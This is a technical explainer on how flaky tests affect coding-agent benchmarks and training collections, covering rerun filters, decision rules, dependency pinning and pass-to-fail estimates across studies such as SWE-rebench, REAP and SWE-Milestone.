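Many quick runs in a row can miss a test that fails only at certain times. One test in the Python study creates a job that runs every five minutes and checks that the next start is at least a second away. It fails if it runs in the last second before a start, which is roughly one second in every 300. Twenty runs at random times would have a 6% chance of including a failure. If each run takes a tenth of a second, 20 runs in a row cover only about two seconds of the five-minute cycle, and the chance falls to about 1%. A test that fails only on 29 February would pass every run on any other day.

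Limiting CPU and memory can make a rare failure common. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the tests of 52 Java, JavaScript and Python projects 300 times in each of 16 configurations. Restricting resources changed the failure rate of 46.5% of the flaky tests by a statistically significant amount, and CPU had the largest effect. One Java test failed twice in 300 runs with four CPU cores and 16 GiB of memory, 18 times with half a GiB of memory, and 80 times with a tenth of a core. At these rates, 20 runs would detect the flakiness about 13% of the time in the first configuration and almost always with a tenth of a core.

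### What happens on another machine

If failure rates depend on the machine, a test that one team finds flaky may look reliable to another. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, checked this with 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had found flaky when run in an unchanged order. On a different computer, 100 plain reruns reproduced the flakiness of 49 tests (36%). They also ran each test 100 times with Shaker, a tool that keeps the processor and memory busy while the test runs, and saw flakiness in 51. The two methods together found 62 of the 137 to be flaky (45%). Of the other 75, 61 passed every run.

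Chance is unlikely to explain so many misses. If a test fails 1.7% of the time, 100 runs have an 83% chance of detecting it. Many of these 137 tests must have started failing less often, unless they were already much less flaky than the typical test in the original study.

Besides the new hardware, another possible reason is that Leal and colleagues ran each test alone, whereas the original researchers ran whole suites. This can make a large difference. In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran Java test suites 4,000 times and found 107 flaky tests. When they ran each of those tests alone another 4,000 times, only 50 of them both passed and failed.

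Flakiness can also disappear when researchers run the whole suite. In 10,000 runs on their own machines, Alshammari and colleagues reproduced 10 of the 20 flaky tests that one research team had reported in the same versions of the Java projects, and 28 of the 70 that another team had reported.

A filter that runs on one machine finds only the tests that are flaky under that machine's conditions. A test with a tight time limit may pass every time on a benchmark builder's fast, idle server, and so stay in the benchmark. The same test may then fail on correct patches when someone evaluates an agent on a busy computer. More runs on the server would do little to prevent this, because the test hardly ever fails there.

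### When runs are not independent

The detection formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs close together on one machine often share the condition that causes a failure, such as a full disk or a broken connection.

To detect flakiness caused by infrastructure, Gruber and colleagues split the 200 fixed-order runs into ten batches of 20. They ran each batch without interruption on one machine and spread the batches over different machines, hours apart. They attributed a test's flakiness to the infrastructure if its results differed between batches but never within one. By this definition, no single batch of 20 runs could expose any of the 2,158 infrastructure-flaky tests. Many of these failures came from installing libraries, which a benchmark can avoid by distributing containers with everything already installed, but a full disk or a permission error can still affect a container.

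Running a test on many machines can reveal flakiness that repeated runs on one machine would miss. As an extreme case, suppose a test always fails on 10% of machines and always passes on the others. Twenty runs on one machine will never show both outcomes, but one run on each of 20 machines has an 88% chance of showing both, the same as in the table for independent runs with p = 0.1.

Repeated runs can also cause failures. Lam and colleagues describe three Java tests that share 152 network ports, the numbered channels through which programs communicate. Each test marks a port as used by creating a file that it never deletes. After 50 runs of all three tests, only two ports are left, so one test fails in the 51st run and all three fail in every run after that. The researchers moved to a fresh virtual machine after every 100 runs, so the tests failed about half the time. The tests would never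 have run out of ports on a grader that starts a fresh container for each patch, but a builder who repeated the suite 100 times in one container would have removed all three.

Kim and colleagues found 21 flaky tests in Qiskit 0.45.1, none in 0.45.2 and 18 in 0.45.3. They warn that seeing no failures doesn't prove a test is reliable, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. A test with the median failure rate would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing 10,000 independent runs in a row. More likely, the code or the conditions on the machines changed.

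Rerunning a failed test immediately can have the same problem. Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in *230,439 Test Failures Later*, cite an experiment in which the rerun feature of Maven, the Java build tool, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), 10,406 of 35,634 flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20. These build counts leave out flaky builds whose outcome never changed in the observed runs.

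### Tests that fail together

The formula for a whole task also assumes that different tests fail independently. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) contradicts this with data from 10,000 runs of 24 Java projects. Three-quarters of the 810 flaky tests belonged to groups whose tests tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. The main causes were unreliable networks and outside services, which many tests can depend on.

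The grader rejects fewer correct patches than the formula predicts when flaky tests tend to fail together. If the 20 tests with a failure rate of 0.0009 always failed together, the grader would reject a correct patch 0.09% of the time, compared with 1.8% if they failed independently. In general, the rejection rate for the whole list lies between the highest individual failure rate and the sum of all the rates. It reaches the sum only if no two tests ever fail in the same run.

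Among the Java projects Lam and colleagues studied, 14 modules had more than one flaky test. The overall failure rate equaled the highest individual rate in three modules, equaled the sum of the individual rates in six, and fell in between in the other five. Adding up the individual rates therefore gives a safe upper limit on a task's failure rate, but sometimes overestimates it considerably.

Grouping also affects the search for flaky tests, because a single run can expose the whole group when the shared cause occurs, but none of the tests looks suspicious until then. Three runs of 20 tests at this rate have about a 5% chance of showing at least one failure if the tests fail independently, but a 0.3% chance if they always fail together.

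### Changing the conditions between runs

A builder can often learn more by varying the conditions between runs than by repeating the same ones. Shuffling the tests is the most effective way to find those that depend on the order they run in. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 31 random orders are enough to be 95% sure of exposing a typical order-dependent test. Repeating a single order would not reliably expose it, however many times the tests were run.

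Shuffling can also expose other kinds of flaky test. In the Java study by Lam and colleagues, 70 of 98 tests had failure rates that differed significantly between orders. One test, which has to start a server within a time limit, failed 39% of the time when run alone and between 0% and 20% of the time in the full suite, depending on the order. Earlier tests can cause Java to compile the relevant code into a faster form, which lets the server start in time. The researchers therefore recommend running the tests a few times in each of many orders.

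Adding load works well for tests that are sensitive to timing. Leal and colleagues give the example of a test that sends two web requests through a recording program and immediately checks that both were recorded. It passed all 100 plain runs but failed 51 of 100 under load, because the program hadn't always recorded the second request in time. Across the whole sample, however, Shaker had no clear advantage. It found 13 flaky tests that plain reruns missed, but missed 11 that plain reruns found. Processor load doesn't change the odds of an unlucky random draw, and Shaker's settings came from earlier work on Java and Android, so they may not have suited Python.

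A programmer who suspects a particular timing problem can test for it directly. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java test that writes two files, each stamped with the time to the nearest second, and checks that they are identical. The test fails only if the second changes between the two writes. The researchers made it fail every time by inserting a two-second pause between them. With the pause, one run is enough, where plain repetition might take thousands, but someone has to read the test and work out where to put the pause.

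Harsher conditions can also produce failures that would never occur in normal use. Kim and colleagues first ran the Qiskit tests with more parallel work than the project's developers normally use. After the developers pointed this out, the researchers reduced the parallelism and saw less flakiness. For a benchmark, removing every test that fails under extreme load would keep those tests from failing correct patches on slow machines, but it would also remove checks that might catch wrong patches, as test 4 caught Patch B in the invented example.

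A second machine can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. Splitting 100 runs among several computers and times of day doesn't reduce the chance of finding a flaky test when the runs are independent, because the formula depends only on the total number of runs. When failures persist on one machine or last for an hour, splitting the runs makes them more likely to include both a pass and a failure.

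## How benchmark builders filter out flaky tests

Published filters range from no reruns to 50 runs per task, and several builders don't say how many runs they used. *Multi-SWE-bench* describes one run of the suite in each state of the code, so it relies on discarding any task with a P2F test to protect against flaky tests. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, collected 21,336 Python tasks automatically and likewise describe a single comparison of the code before and after each fix. Their rule is stricter because every test in the test patch has to pass after the fix, whatever its result before. In the invented example, the test that depends on a web server passes half the time. It would get its task discarded half the time under this rule and a quarter of the time under the rule in *Multi-SWE-bench*.

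Microsoft's *SWE-bench Goes Live!* repeated the before-and-after comparison "multiple times" and kept only tasks whose results never changed. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories, ran the tests "several times" with the reference patch applied and dropped any problem whose tests didn't pass consistently. Neither paper gives the number of runs, so readers can't tell how flaky a test could be and still have a good chance of passing the filter. SWE-Bench Pro also checks only the fixed code, so it can't detect a fail-to-pass test that sometimes passes without the fix.

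The builders of training collections tend to be more specific. These collections are used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for the attempts that the grader accepts. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) ran each of 33,049 tasks in 20 languages three times and kept the 32,079 whose results stayed the same. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes eight reruns, with the expected results required both before and after the reference patch. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports running the original SWE-rebench tasks 50 times and finding inconsistent results, caused mostly by calls to outside services and small numerical inaccuracies.

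Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes cleaning up other people's training collections by retrying failed runs of the reference patch. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from Meta's production code and counted only the last of three runs.

| Collection | Runs | Code that was run | What is removed | Loss to flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | 1 per state | Untouched, before and after the fix | Whole task | Not stated |
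| SWE-rebench | 1 per state | Before and after | Whole task | Not stated |
| *SWE-bench Goes Live!* | "Multiple" | Before and after | Whole task | Not stated |
| SWE-bench Pro v1 | "Several" | After | Whole task | Not stated |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 3 | Before and after | Whole task | 970 of 33,049 tasks (2.9%) |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 8 | Before and after | Not stated | Not stated |
| Long-context agent training | 50 | Not stated | Whole task | Not separated: all filters together cut 21,336 tasks to 7,249 |
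| Prime Intellect, R2E-Gym collection | Up to 10 retries of a failure | After, with separate checks of the empty patch | Whole task | 56 of 4,578 tasks (1.2%), including other defects |
| REAP | 3, of which the last counts | Before | Single test | Not stated |

If a P2P test fails by chance in 10% of runs, with or without the fix, three runs in each state would expose it 47% of the time, eight in each state 81% of the time, and 50 runs in a single state almost always. If the test fails in only 1% of runs, the chances drop to 6%, 15% and 39%.

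The 2.9% for SWE-rebench V2 is therefore a lower limit on the share of tasks with flaky tests. It is also the only figure in the table that isolates the effect of reruns. Prime Intellect later reduced the same 32,079 tasks to 6,275, partly by dropping entire languages whose container images were broken, so most of the reduction may be unrelated to flakiness.

### REAP: one deciding run on the old code

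Meta keeps its code in a monorepo, a single repository shared across the company. Old versions are hard to run because compilers and command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days and the code-search services index only recent code. Jha and colleagues therefore start from the current code and undo one change. Each change comes from a real session in which a developer made a request to Meta's coding assistant and the company later merged the result. The agent under evaluation receives the code without that change, along with the developer's original request.

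The pipeline selects the tests as follows:

1. It removes requests that tests can't check, such as changes to documentation alone, and requests that identify the original change, which an agent could look up.
2. A build service suggests tests that the changed files are likely to affect. The pipeline considers only tests that passed when last run on the current code and that nobody has marked as disabled or flaky.
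3. An agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the source of each suggested test and keeps those that are connected to the change.
4. The pipeline runs each remaining test three times on the old code. The test becomes F2P only if the third run fails.
5. If the log of the third run matches a known pattern of temporary failure, such as a timeout in the test runner, the pipeline drops the test.

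The first two runs are a warm-up. Each test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Meta's build system sets up on demand, and early runs often fail because the sandbox isn't ready. An earlier version of the pipeline used a single run, and some tests unrelated to the change failed for reasons like this. They looked like F2P tests but later passed even with an empty patch, which inflated the agents' scores.

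Jha and colleagues don't run the tests on the fixed code at this stage. They assume that each candidate passes there, since it passed when last run on the current code. Suppose a test always fails on the old code, but also fails in a fifth of runs on the fixed code. Unless someone has already marked it as flaky, there is an 80% chance that it passed its last run on the current code, and the three runs on the old code can't reveal the problem. If the test is included in the benchmark, it will reject one correct patch in five.

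Relying on one run also means that a chance failure on the old code can get a test labeled F2P. If a test fails on the old code in a proportion p of runs for reasons unrelated to the change, and the log doesn't reveal this, the test becomes F2P with probability p. Requiring all three runs to fail would reduce this probability to p³ if the runs are independent, or from 10% to 0.1% for a test that fails one run in ten. The stricter rule would exclude almost no genuine F2P tests, because they should fail all three runs anyway, whether the sandbox or the missing change causes each failure. REAP's rule ignores passes during the warm-up, although they are direct evidence that a test can pass without the change.

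The relevance check in step 3 reduces the risk by leaving fewer tests that could fail by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates detect the change, the other 900 pass without it, and 1% of deciding runs fail for a temporary reason. About nine tests would be wrongly labeled F2P, in addition to the 100 real ones. If the relevance check first cut the 900 to 100, there would be about one. The check agreed with human annotators on 43 of 50 test pairs, which is good given that the two annotators initially agreed with each other only 70% of the time. But a relevant test can still be flaky. The web-server test in the invented example would pass the relevance check because it calls `average`.

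The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks, and the median task has one F2P test. So in at least half of the tasks, a single deciding run determined the only test of the requested change. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, with the top three within about one percentage point of each other. One task is worth 0.76 points, so one or two false F2P tests could change the order of the top three. Jha and colleagues advise against using these scores to choose between them, because the differences are smaller than the variation between evaluation runs.

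### What different decision rules let through

When the reference patch passes some runs and fails others, the builder needs a rule for whether to keep the task. The strictest common rule keeps a task only if every run passes. A builder could also keep it if most runs pass, or retry a failed run until it passes. The table shows the probability that each rule keeps a task, given how often its tests all pass with the reference patch:

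| Share of runs that pass | All of 5 runs must pass | Most of 5 runs must pass | One pass in up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 40% |

Of the three rules, only the all-pass rule removes many tasks with a 10% failure rate. A majority vote keeps nearly all of them, and each task it keeps would then reject a tenth of correct patches when grading uses a single run.

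The all-pass rule can also discard tasks whose tests are reliable, because a run can fail when the infrastructure does. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that the environment or the grader failed in 0.4% of attempts in its validation runs. At that rate, a filter requiring 16 clean runs would discard about 6% of tasks with perfectly reliable tests, and one requiring 50 would discard 18%. A builder can avoid this by recording infrastructure failures separately and repeating those runs, if the logs clearly distinguish them from test failures.

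Retrying has the same purpose. Prime Intellect retried failures of the reference patch up to ten times "to separate flaky from deterministically broken" tasks. This works well because a task with a broken container will fail every attempt, but it is a poor way to decide which tasks are reliable. A task that passes one run in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, or 91% if the ten retries are in addition to the first run. If the builder keeps that task, the grader will reject a correct patch four times out of five, so in reinforcement learning the model would usually get no reward for a correct solution.

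Prime Intellect also ran independent second passes on some collections to catch tasks with inconsistent results. How much this helps depends on whether the second pass allows retries, which the company doesn't specify. For a task that passes one run in five, the overall chance of being kept falls to 18% if the second pass is a single run, but is still 80% if it also allows ten attempts.

Most of the 56 tasks that the company dropped from R2E-Gym, a collection of Python tasks, involved network or timing problems in the networking libraries aiohttp and Tornado. A task that passes half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten attempts in a row. The dropped tasks must therefore have failed almost every time, unless another check removed them. Tasks from the same libraries that fail less often probably remain.

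Repeated attempts are much more useful with the empty patch than with the reference patch, because each extra run gives a flaky test another chance to pass, and a pass with the empty patch exposes the problem. Prime Intellect ran each collection it checked with the empty patch several times and dropped the tasks that came out as solved. If an F2P test passes without the fix in one run out of five, ten such runs would catch it 89% of the time.

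A benchmark user can also keep the flaky tasks and grade each patch several times. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of what models achieve with many attempts at the same problem, found flaky tests in 34 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (11%). For these tasks, the researchers graded every patch 11 times and took the majority verdict. If a task's tests fail by chance in 20% of runs, majority voting lowers the chance of rejecting a correct patch from 20% to about 1%.

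The drawback is that a majority vote treats every intermittent failure as a flaw in the test. An agent's patch may introduce a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in a certain order. If this makes the tests fail in 20% of runs, the vote will accept the patch 99% of the time. Running the tests repeatedly on the reference patch would help to distinguish flaky tests from faulty patches, because a fault in the agent's code wouldn't affect those runs.

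### What filtering costs

A builder who removes a flaky P2P test keeps the task but loses whatever that test checked. Suppose a web server has only one test that sends many requests at once, and it occasionally times out. If the builder removes this test, an agent could delete the lock that stops two requests from changing the same record at the same time, and every remaining test might still pass. In that case, removing the test would reduce false rejections but cause a false acceptance.

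Removing an F2P test often removes the task as well, since 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one.

Most builders in the comparison above discard the whole task if any test is inconsistent. This avoids weakening the task's tests, but makes tasks from projects with large test suites more likely to be discarded. Suppose each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a different result during the filtering runs, independently of the others. A task with 50 tests would have a 5% chance of being discarded, and one with 3,000 tests a 95% chance. Tasks from the same project share most of their tests, so one flaky test can remove many tasks at once. The three-run filter for SWE-rebench V2 eliminated every remaining task from 84 of its 3,701 repositories.

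*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which describes a way to train coding agents without containers, excludes individual tests from some SWE-bench tasks and skips other tasks entirely because of environment or network problems that its builders found hard to fix. Excluding individual tests keeps some tasks usable, but a score on the edited version is no longer strictly comparable with a score on the original.

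Filtering also changes what kinds of problem remain. A good test for a race condition might fail in 30% of runs on the old code, because the fault is intermittent, and never fail after the fix. Builders who require a test to fail in each of three runs on the old code would accept this one only 2.7% of the time. Excluding it is defensible, since an empty patch would pass in 70% of gradings, but it leaves the benchmark with few race conditions. A builder could keep such a task by running the test ten times for each patch and requiring every run to pass, which would reduce the empty patch's chance of passing to about 3%.

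The losses from R2E-Gym fit the same pattern, since aiohttp and Tornado both exist to handle many network connections at once. Builders also exclude some concurrent systems before any filtering. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues used only projects that fit in one container, which leaves out many systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue.

Filtering may also leave easier tasks, but this is less clear. Agents might score lower on the tasks that filters remove, since concurrent and networked code is hard for people to debug. *Large Language Monkeys* reports the same trend in its SWE-bench Lite results with and without the 34 flaky tasks, which is weak evidence against a large effect. That comparison covers one benchmark from 2024 and can't show what happens when a filter removes most of a collection.

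### Removing the cause instead

A builder who finds out why a test is flaky can sometimes make it reliable and keep it. Builders usually check software dependencies first. Many Python projects don't specify exact library versions, so the installer picks the newest ones, and the same task can behave differently when someone rebuilds its container. *Large Language Monkeys* describes a SWE-bench Lite task from Astropy that was flaky for SWE-bench's developers but not in the paper's own runs, and gives unpinned library versions as the suspected cause.

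Benchmark builders pin dependency versions in several ways. For the original SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues recorded every installed version after the first successful setup and reused that list for later rebuilds. This makes a working environment repeatable, though its libraries may be newer than the project. For SWE-bench-Live, Microsoft's team placed a proxy between the installer and Python's package index that offers only versions released by the date of the base commit. An old project therefore gets libraries from its own time, which makes its environment more likely to work in the first place.

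A ready-made container image goes further, because it stores the installed files. Badertdinov and colleagues distribute such images with SWE-rebench V2, but warn that outside resources can still change or disappear. In Scala and similar languages, the order and names of tests in the printed output can also vary between runs, which can make stable tests look flaky. To avoid this, they had the test runner write a structured report where possible.

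Disconnecting the network removes another source of variation and keeps agents from downloading the original fix, but some tests legitimately need the network. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, examined 120 tasks from SWE-bench Pro v1 and accepted a task for offline grading only if the reference patch passed three runs and the empty patch failed three. Of these, 113 qualified. In one of the other seven, a Go task, the reference patch passed when its modules (Go's units of shared code) were available, but failed every offline run because it couldn't download them.

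One remedy is to store the modules that the reference patch needs, but this can bias the grader against patches that need other modules. Ding and colleagues selected 11 Go tasks whose reference patches changed module versions, and stored modules based on those patches. All 11 reference patches passed offline, but six of 15 coding-agent patches that the official grader had accepted failed. In one task, three models had each added a version of a library that the reference patch didn't use. All six patches passed once the researchers supplied the missing modules. Six in 15 isn't an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers chose these tasks for their risk. Running offline caused no rejections among 59 accepted Go patches from the ordinary sample.

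Random choices are easier to control, because a random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. With a fixed seed, the card-shuffling test that fails 2% of the time would give the same result in every run. Python also varies the order of text items in a set between runs, unless the builder fixes a separate seed. Neither setting guarantees the same result for every correct patch. If an agent's code draws one extra random number before the shuffle, the card order changes and the test may fail.

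Builders can deal with date-dependent failures by starting each run at the same simulated time. This would make the test that fails just before a five-minute mark behave consistently and keep a stored security certificate from expiring. The clock still has to move forward during the run, because otherwise a program that waits for two seconds to pass might never continue.

Builders can reduce failures caused by slow machines by giving tests more processor time, setting longer time limits and running fewer tests in parallel. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) found that about 70% of flaky failures in the system tests of SAP HANA, a commercial database, were timeouts. Running too many tests in parallel can also exhaust memory. Four of the 120 tasks that Ding and colleagues examined, all from one JavaScript repository, exceeded an 8 GiB memory limit because of their test workers, the processes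 that run tests in parallel. Using fewer workers reduces competition for memory and processor time but makes the suite slower, so the builder may also have to raise the time limit for the whole run.

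## What Pass-to-Fail rates show about a test suite

The Pass-to-Fail (P2F) tests described so far are those that the reference patch breaks. They are a warning about the benchmark, because a fix that maintainers accepted shouldn't normally break their own tests. Papers use the same name for tests that an agent's patch breaks, which usually mean that the agent damaged something. In the notation of the resolved rule, the two are:

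- Reference P2F = { s : exec(s, R∘T) = P and exec(s, R∘T∘G) = F }
- Agent P2F = { s : exec(s, R∘T) = P and exec(s, R∘T∘A) = F }

In the invented example, the reference patch breaks no tests. Patch B, which rounds averages down, breaks test 4, so it has one agent P2F test.

SWE-bench's grader rejects a patch that breaks a pass-to-pass (P2P) test but ignores tests that the reference patch breaks. Comments in the code list these tests as "Not considered", whether they pass or fail with the agent's patch. The grader can report their results, but this option is off by default and doesn't affect the verdict.

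An old test checking that `average([])` crashes, for example, would fail with every correct patch.

A P2F rate also depends on how researchers count tests that ran before a change but not after it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which analyses test results from pull requests, counts only tests present in both runs. SWE-bench's grader normally counts a missing test as failed. If a patch stops 500 previously passing tests from running, the first method counts none of them as P2F and the second counts all 500.

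### Why a reference patch can break a test

There are four main reasons why a test might pass before the reference patch and fail after it:

| Cause | Reruns before the fix | Reruns after the fix | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change of behaviour | Pass | Fail | Read the test and see whether it expects the old behaviour |
| Flaky test | Mixed | Mixed | Look for both results on the same code |
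| Environment failure | Usually pass | Fail until someone fixes the environment | Use a fresh container or another machine |
| Faulty reconstruction of the code | Pass | Fail | Run the test on the project's original commit, where it should pass |

Intended changes produce fewer pass-to-fail (P2F) tests than one might expect. Most active projects use continuous integration (CI), which runs the tests automatically on each proposed change and can block the change if any fail. A developer who changes what a function does therefore has to update its tests in the same pull request. Benchmark builders run the updated tests on both the old and the new code. These tests usually fail on the old code and pass on the new code, which makes them fail-to-pass (F2P).

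Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, measured how often commits to Python libraries turn passing tests into failing ones. He ran each test ten times before a commit and ten times after it, and kept only tests that passed every time before and gave a consistent result after. None of the 1,005 tests that the commits left unedited went from pass to fail. He then ran the old version of every test file that a commit had touched against the new code, and 184 of 10,369 tests (1.8%) went from pass to fail. The 1.8% isn't typical of all commits, because Anand favoured commits that deleted many lines of checks from test files.

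A builder who finds a consistent P2F test should therefore not assume that the developers intended the change. That intent is possible, since some projects merge changes despite failing tests or leave slow tests out of CI. Zero out of 1,005 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or several tests in a suite of thousands.

Environment failures often affect many tests at once. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes "global issues" that affected about 10% of the database's CI builds in July 2021 and made reliable tests look flaky. The researchers excluded these issues by using only builds that ran at least 1,000 tests and passed at least 99% of them. A benchmark builder could use a similar threshold to flag runs for inspection, but shouldn't discard the flagged runs automatically, because a faulty patch can also break hundreds of tests.

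Faulty reconstruction is rare when a benchmark uses a project's real commits, since the developers worked with the same code. It is more likely when the benchmark's builders create a version of the code that never existed. REAP does this by undoing one change in Meta's current code, and SWE-Milestone, described below, does it by reordering commits.

### Running identical code twice

A builder can estimate how many P2F tests to expect from chance alone by running the same code twice and counting the tests that pass the first time and fail the second, since no patch can have caused those failures.

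In *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), researchers ran each commit's test suite 30 times to measure its energy use. One commit in a project called Maker failed five of its 30 runs. If someone had picked two of the 30 runs at random and labeled them "before" and "after", the chance of a pass followed by a failure would have been about 14%. The problem affected only seven of 2,162 commits.

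One pair of runs gives a noisy baseline. Suppose two runs of the old code show six P2F tests, and a comparison of the old and fixed code shows nine. The difference of three could easily be due to chance. Twenty runs of the old code would give ten separate pairs and a much more reliable average.

Rerunning only the P2F tests takes less compute than rerunning the whole suite. A test that fails 1% of the time is hard to catch, but once it has failed on the fixed code, an independent rerun has a 99% chance of passing and showing that the test is flaky. If a persistent problem such as a full disk caused the failure, the test has to be rerun on another machine or at another time.

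### Estimating how many F2P tests are accidents

Random failures produce F2P tests as often as P2F tests. Suppose a test fails with probability p in every run, regardless of the patch. It goes from pass to fail if it passes the first run, with probability 1 − p, and fails the second, with probability p. It goes from fail to pass if these happen in the opposite order. With independent runs, the probabilities are:

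- P2F: (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p)
- F2P: p × (1 − p) = p(1 − p)

Adding these probabilities over a whole suite gives the same expected number of accidental P2F and F2P tests. Once a builder has ruled out the other causes of P2F results, the number of unexplained P2F tests therefore estimates how many F2P tests are accidental.

For example, if a benchmark has 100 tasks, 3,000 tests per task and 150 F2P tests in total, and 12 tests go from pass to fail without explanation, the P2F rate is only 0.004% of the 300,000 results. But about 12 of the 150 F2P tests, or 8%, probably went from fail to pass by accident too. Because the F2P list is so much shorter than the full set of results, a substantial share of it can be accidental even when the P2F rate is tiny.

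The estimate is rough. If the flaky tests fail independently, the true number of accidents could easily be from 2 to 22. If they tend to fail together, the range is wider.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **The fix doesn't change the failure rate.** If a test fails with probability b before the fix and a after it, its chance of becoming F2P exceeds its chance of becoming P2F by b − a. The race-condition test that fails in 30% of runs before the fix and never after it has a 30% chance of becoming F2P and no chance of becoming P2F.
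- **The order of the runs doesn't matter.** In REAP, early runs often fail because the sandbox isn't ready, which would produce extra F2P tests if the old code ran first. The Java tests that gradually use up network ports would produce extra P2F tests.
- **The builder treats both versions alike.** A filter like SWE-Bench Pro's, which reruns only the fixed code, removes P2F tests but can leave accidental F2P tests in place.
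- **The count includes discarded tasks.** The final version of *Multi-SWE-bench* has no P2F tests because of its filter, but its other tasks can still contain accidental F2P tests.
- **The test can run before the fix.** A none-to-pass (N2P) test can't go from pass to fail, so P2F tests provide no estimate of how many N2P tests are flaky.

The runs don't have to be independent. If failures tend to persist from one run to the next, accidental pass-to-fail and fail-to-pass results both become rarer, but they remain equally likely as long as the order of the runs doesn't matter.

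Most flaky tests end up on the P2P list, as these probabilities for two independent runs show:

| Failure rate p | Pass, pass (P2P) | Pass, fail (P2F) | Fail, pass (F2P) | Fail, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |

If every flaky test failed 1% of the time, the P2P list would contain about 99 flaky tests for each one that went from pass to fail. At a 10% failure rate, it would contain nine. The P2F count alone isn't enough to tell which rate applies.

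The estimate is most useful to someone who has a benchmark's published counts but can't run its tests. A benchmark's builder can find accidental F2P tests directly by rerunning the F2P list on the old code, where genuine F2P tests should keep failing, though perhaps few builders do this. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 847 of 996 F2P results came from a single usable run. Repeated runs supported 41 of the other 149 results and conflicted for 108. These 149 may not be representative, but the conflicts are a good reason not to rely on one run.

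### How often flaky tests explain new failures at Google

Google's experience suggests checking for flakiness first when a test changes from pass to fail. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 84% of the pass-to-fail changes in the company's CI system involved a flaky test. Almost 16% of Google's tests had some flakiness, but only about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result.

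The 84% is a share of changes from pass to fail, so it is compatible with the figure Luo and colleagues gave two years earlier, that flaky tests caused 4.56% of all test failures at Google. Suppose a commit breaks one test, which then fails 50 times before someone repairs it. Those 50 failures include only one change from pass to fail. A flaky test that fails at random in 5% of 1,000 runs also fails about 50 times, but nearly every failure follows a pass, so it changes from pass to fail about 47 times. Flaky tests can therefore cause most changes from pass to fail but only a small share of failures.

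A real fault can also make a flaky test fail, and Micco warns that developers often ignore these failures. When a reader asked how many flaky tests were caused by real faults in the product, Micco replied that Google didn't keep an accurate count. The 84% is therefore an upper limit on the share of new failures caused by flakiness in the tests themselves.

It also can't be applied directly to a benchmark. Reference patches have usually passed review and CI, which should leave fewer genuine failures and raise the flaky share. Filtering out flaky tests before counting lowers that share.

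A later post on Google's testing blog reports that around 63,000 tests, less than 2% of the total, had a flaky run in one week. Many flaky tests won't fail in any particular week, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Google's tests had become more reliable since 2016.

A company with a continuous record of test results can look for flakiness without extra runs. *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (2025) classifies a change in a test's result as flaky if the result changes again within three CI cycles, and most of the changes in its data met this condition. The rule will misclassify some real faults that developers fix quickly. It also doesn't suit a benchmark with one "before" result and one "after" result, because there are no later results to check.

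### SWE-Milestone's quality checks

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the P2F rate to check the quality of a benchmark of long-running development. The benchmark has 98 graded milestones from seven repositories in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of commits that together achieve one goal, such as moving to a new version of a database library. An agent works through a repository's milestones in a single codebase, so its earlier mistakes remain unless it repairs them.

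The DeepCommit pipeline reorders a project's commits to build the milestones, because the project may have merged part of feature B before finishing feature A, even though B depends on A. Language-model agents group the commits and work out which milestones depend on which. The pipeline then starts from an old release and applies the commits in an order that respects those dependencies.

This creates versions of the code that the original developers never tested, so the usual assurance from CI is missing. A commit may refer to a module that arrives only in a later milestone, or a test may expect code that isn't there yet. The researchers therefore check each reconstructed version:

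- The code must build, and the test framework must be able to list its tests before and after the milestone.
- At most 0.10% of tests may end in an error from the environment or setup.
- Of 4,090 test names in the original commits, 3,563 (87.1%) appeared among the tests that the framework found.
- The test suite runs three times per milestone, and any test with inconsistent results is removed. This eliminated between 0 and 16 tests per repository.
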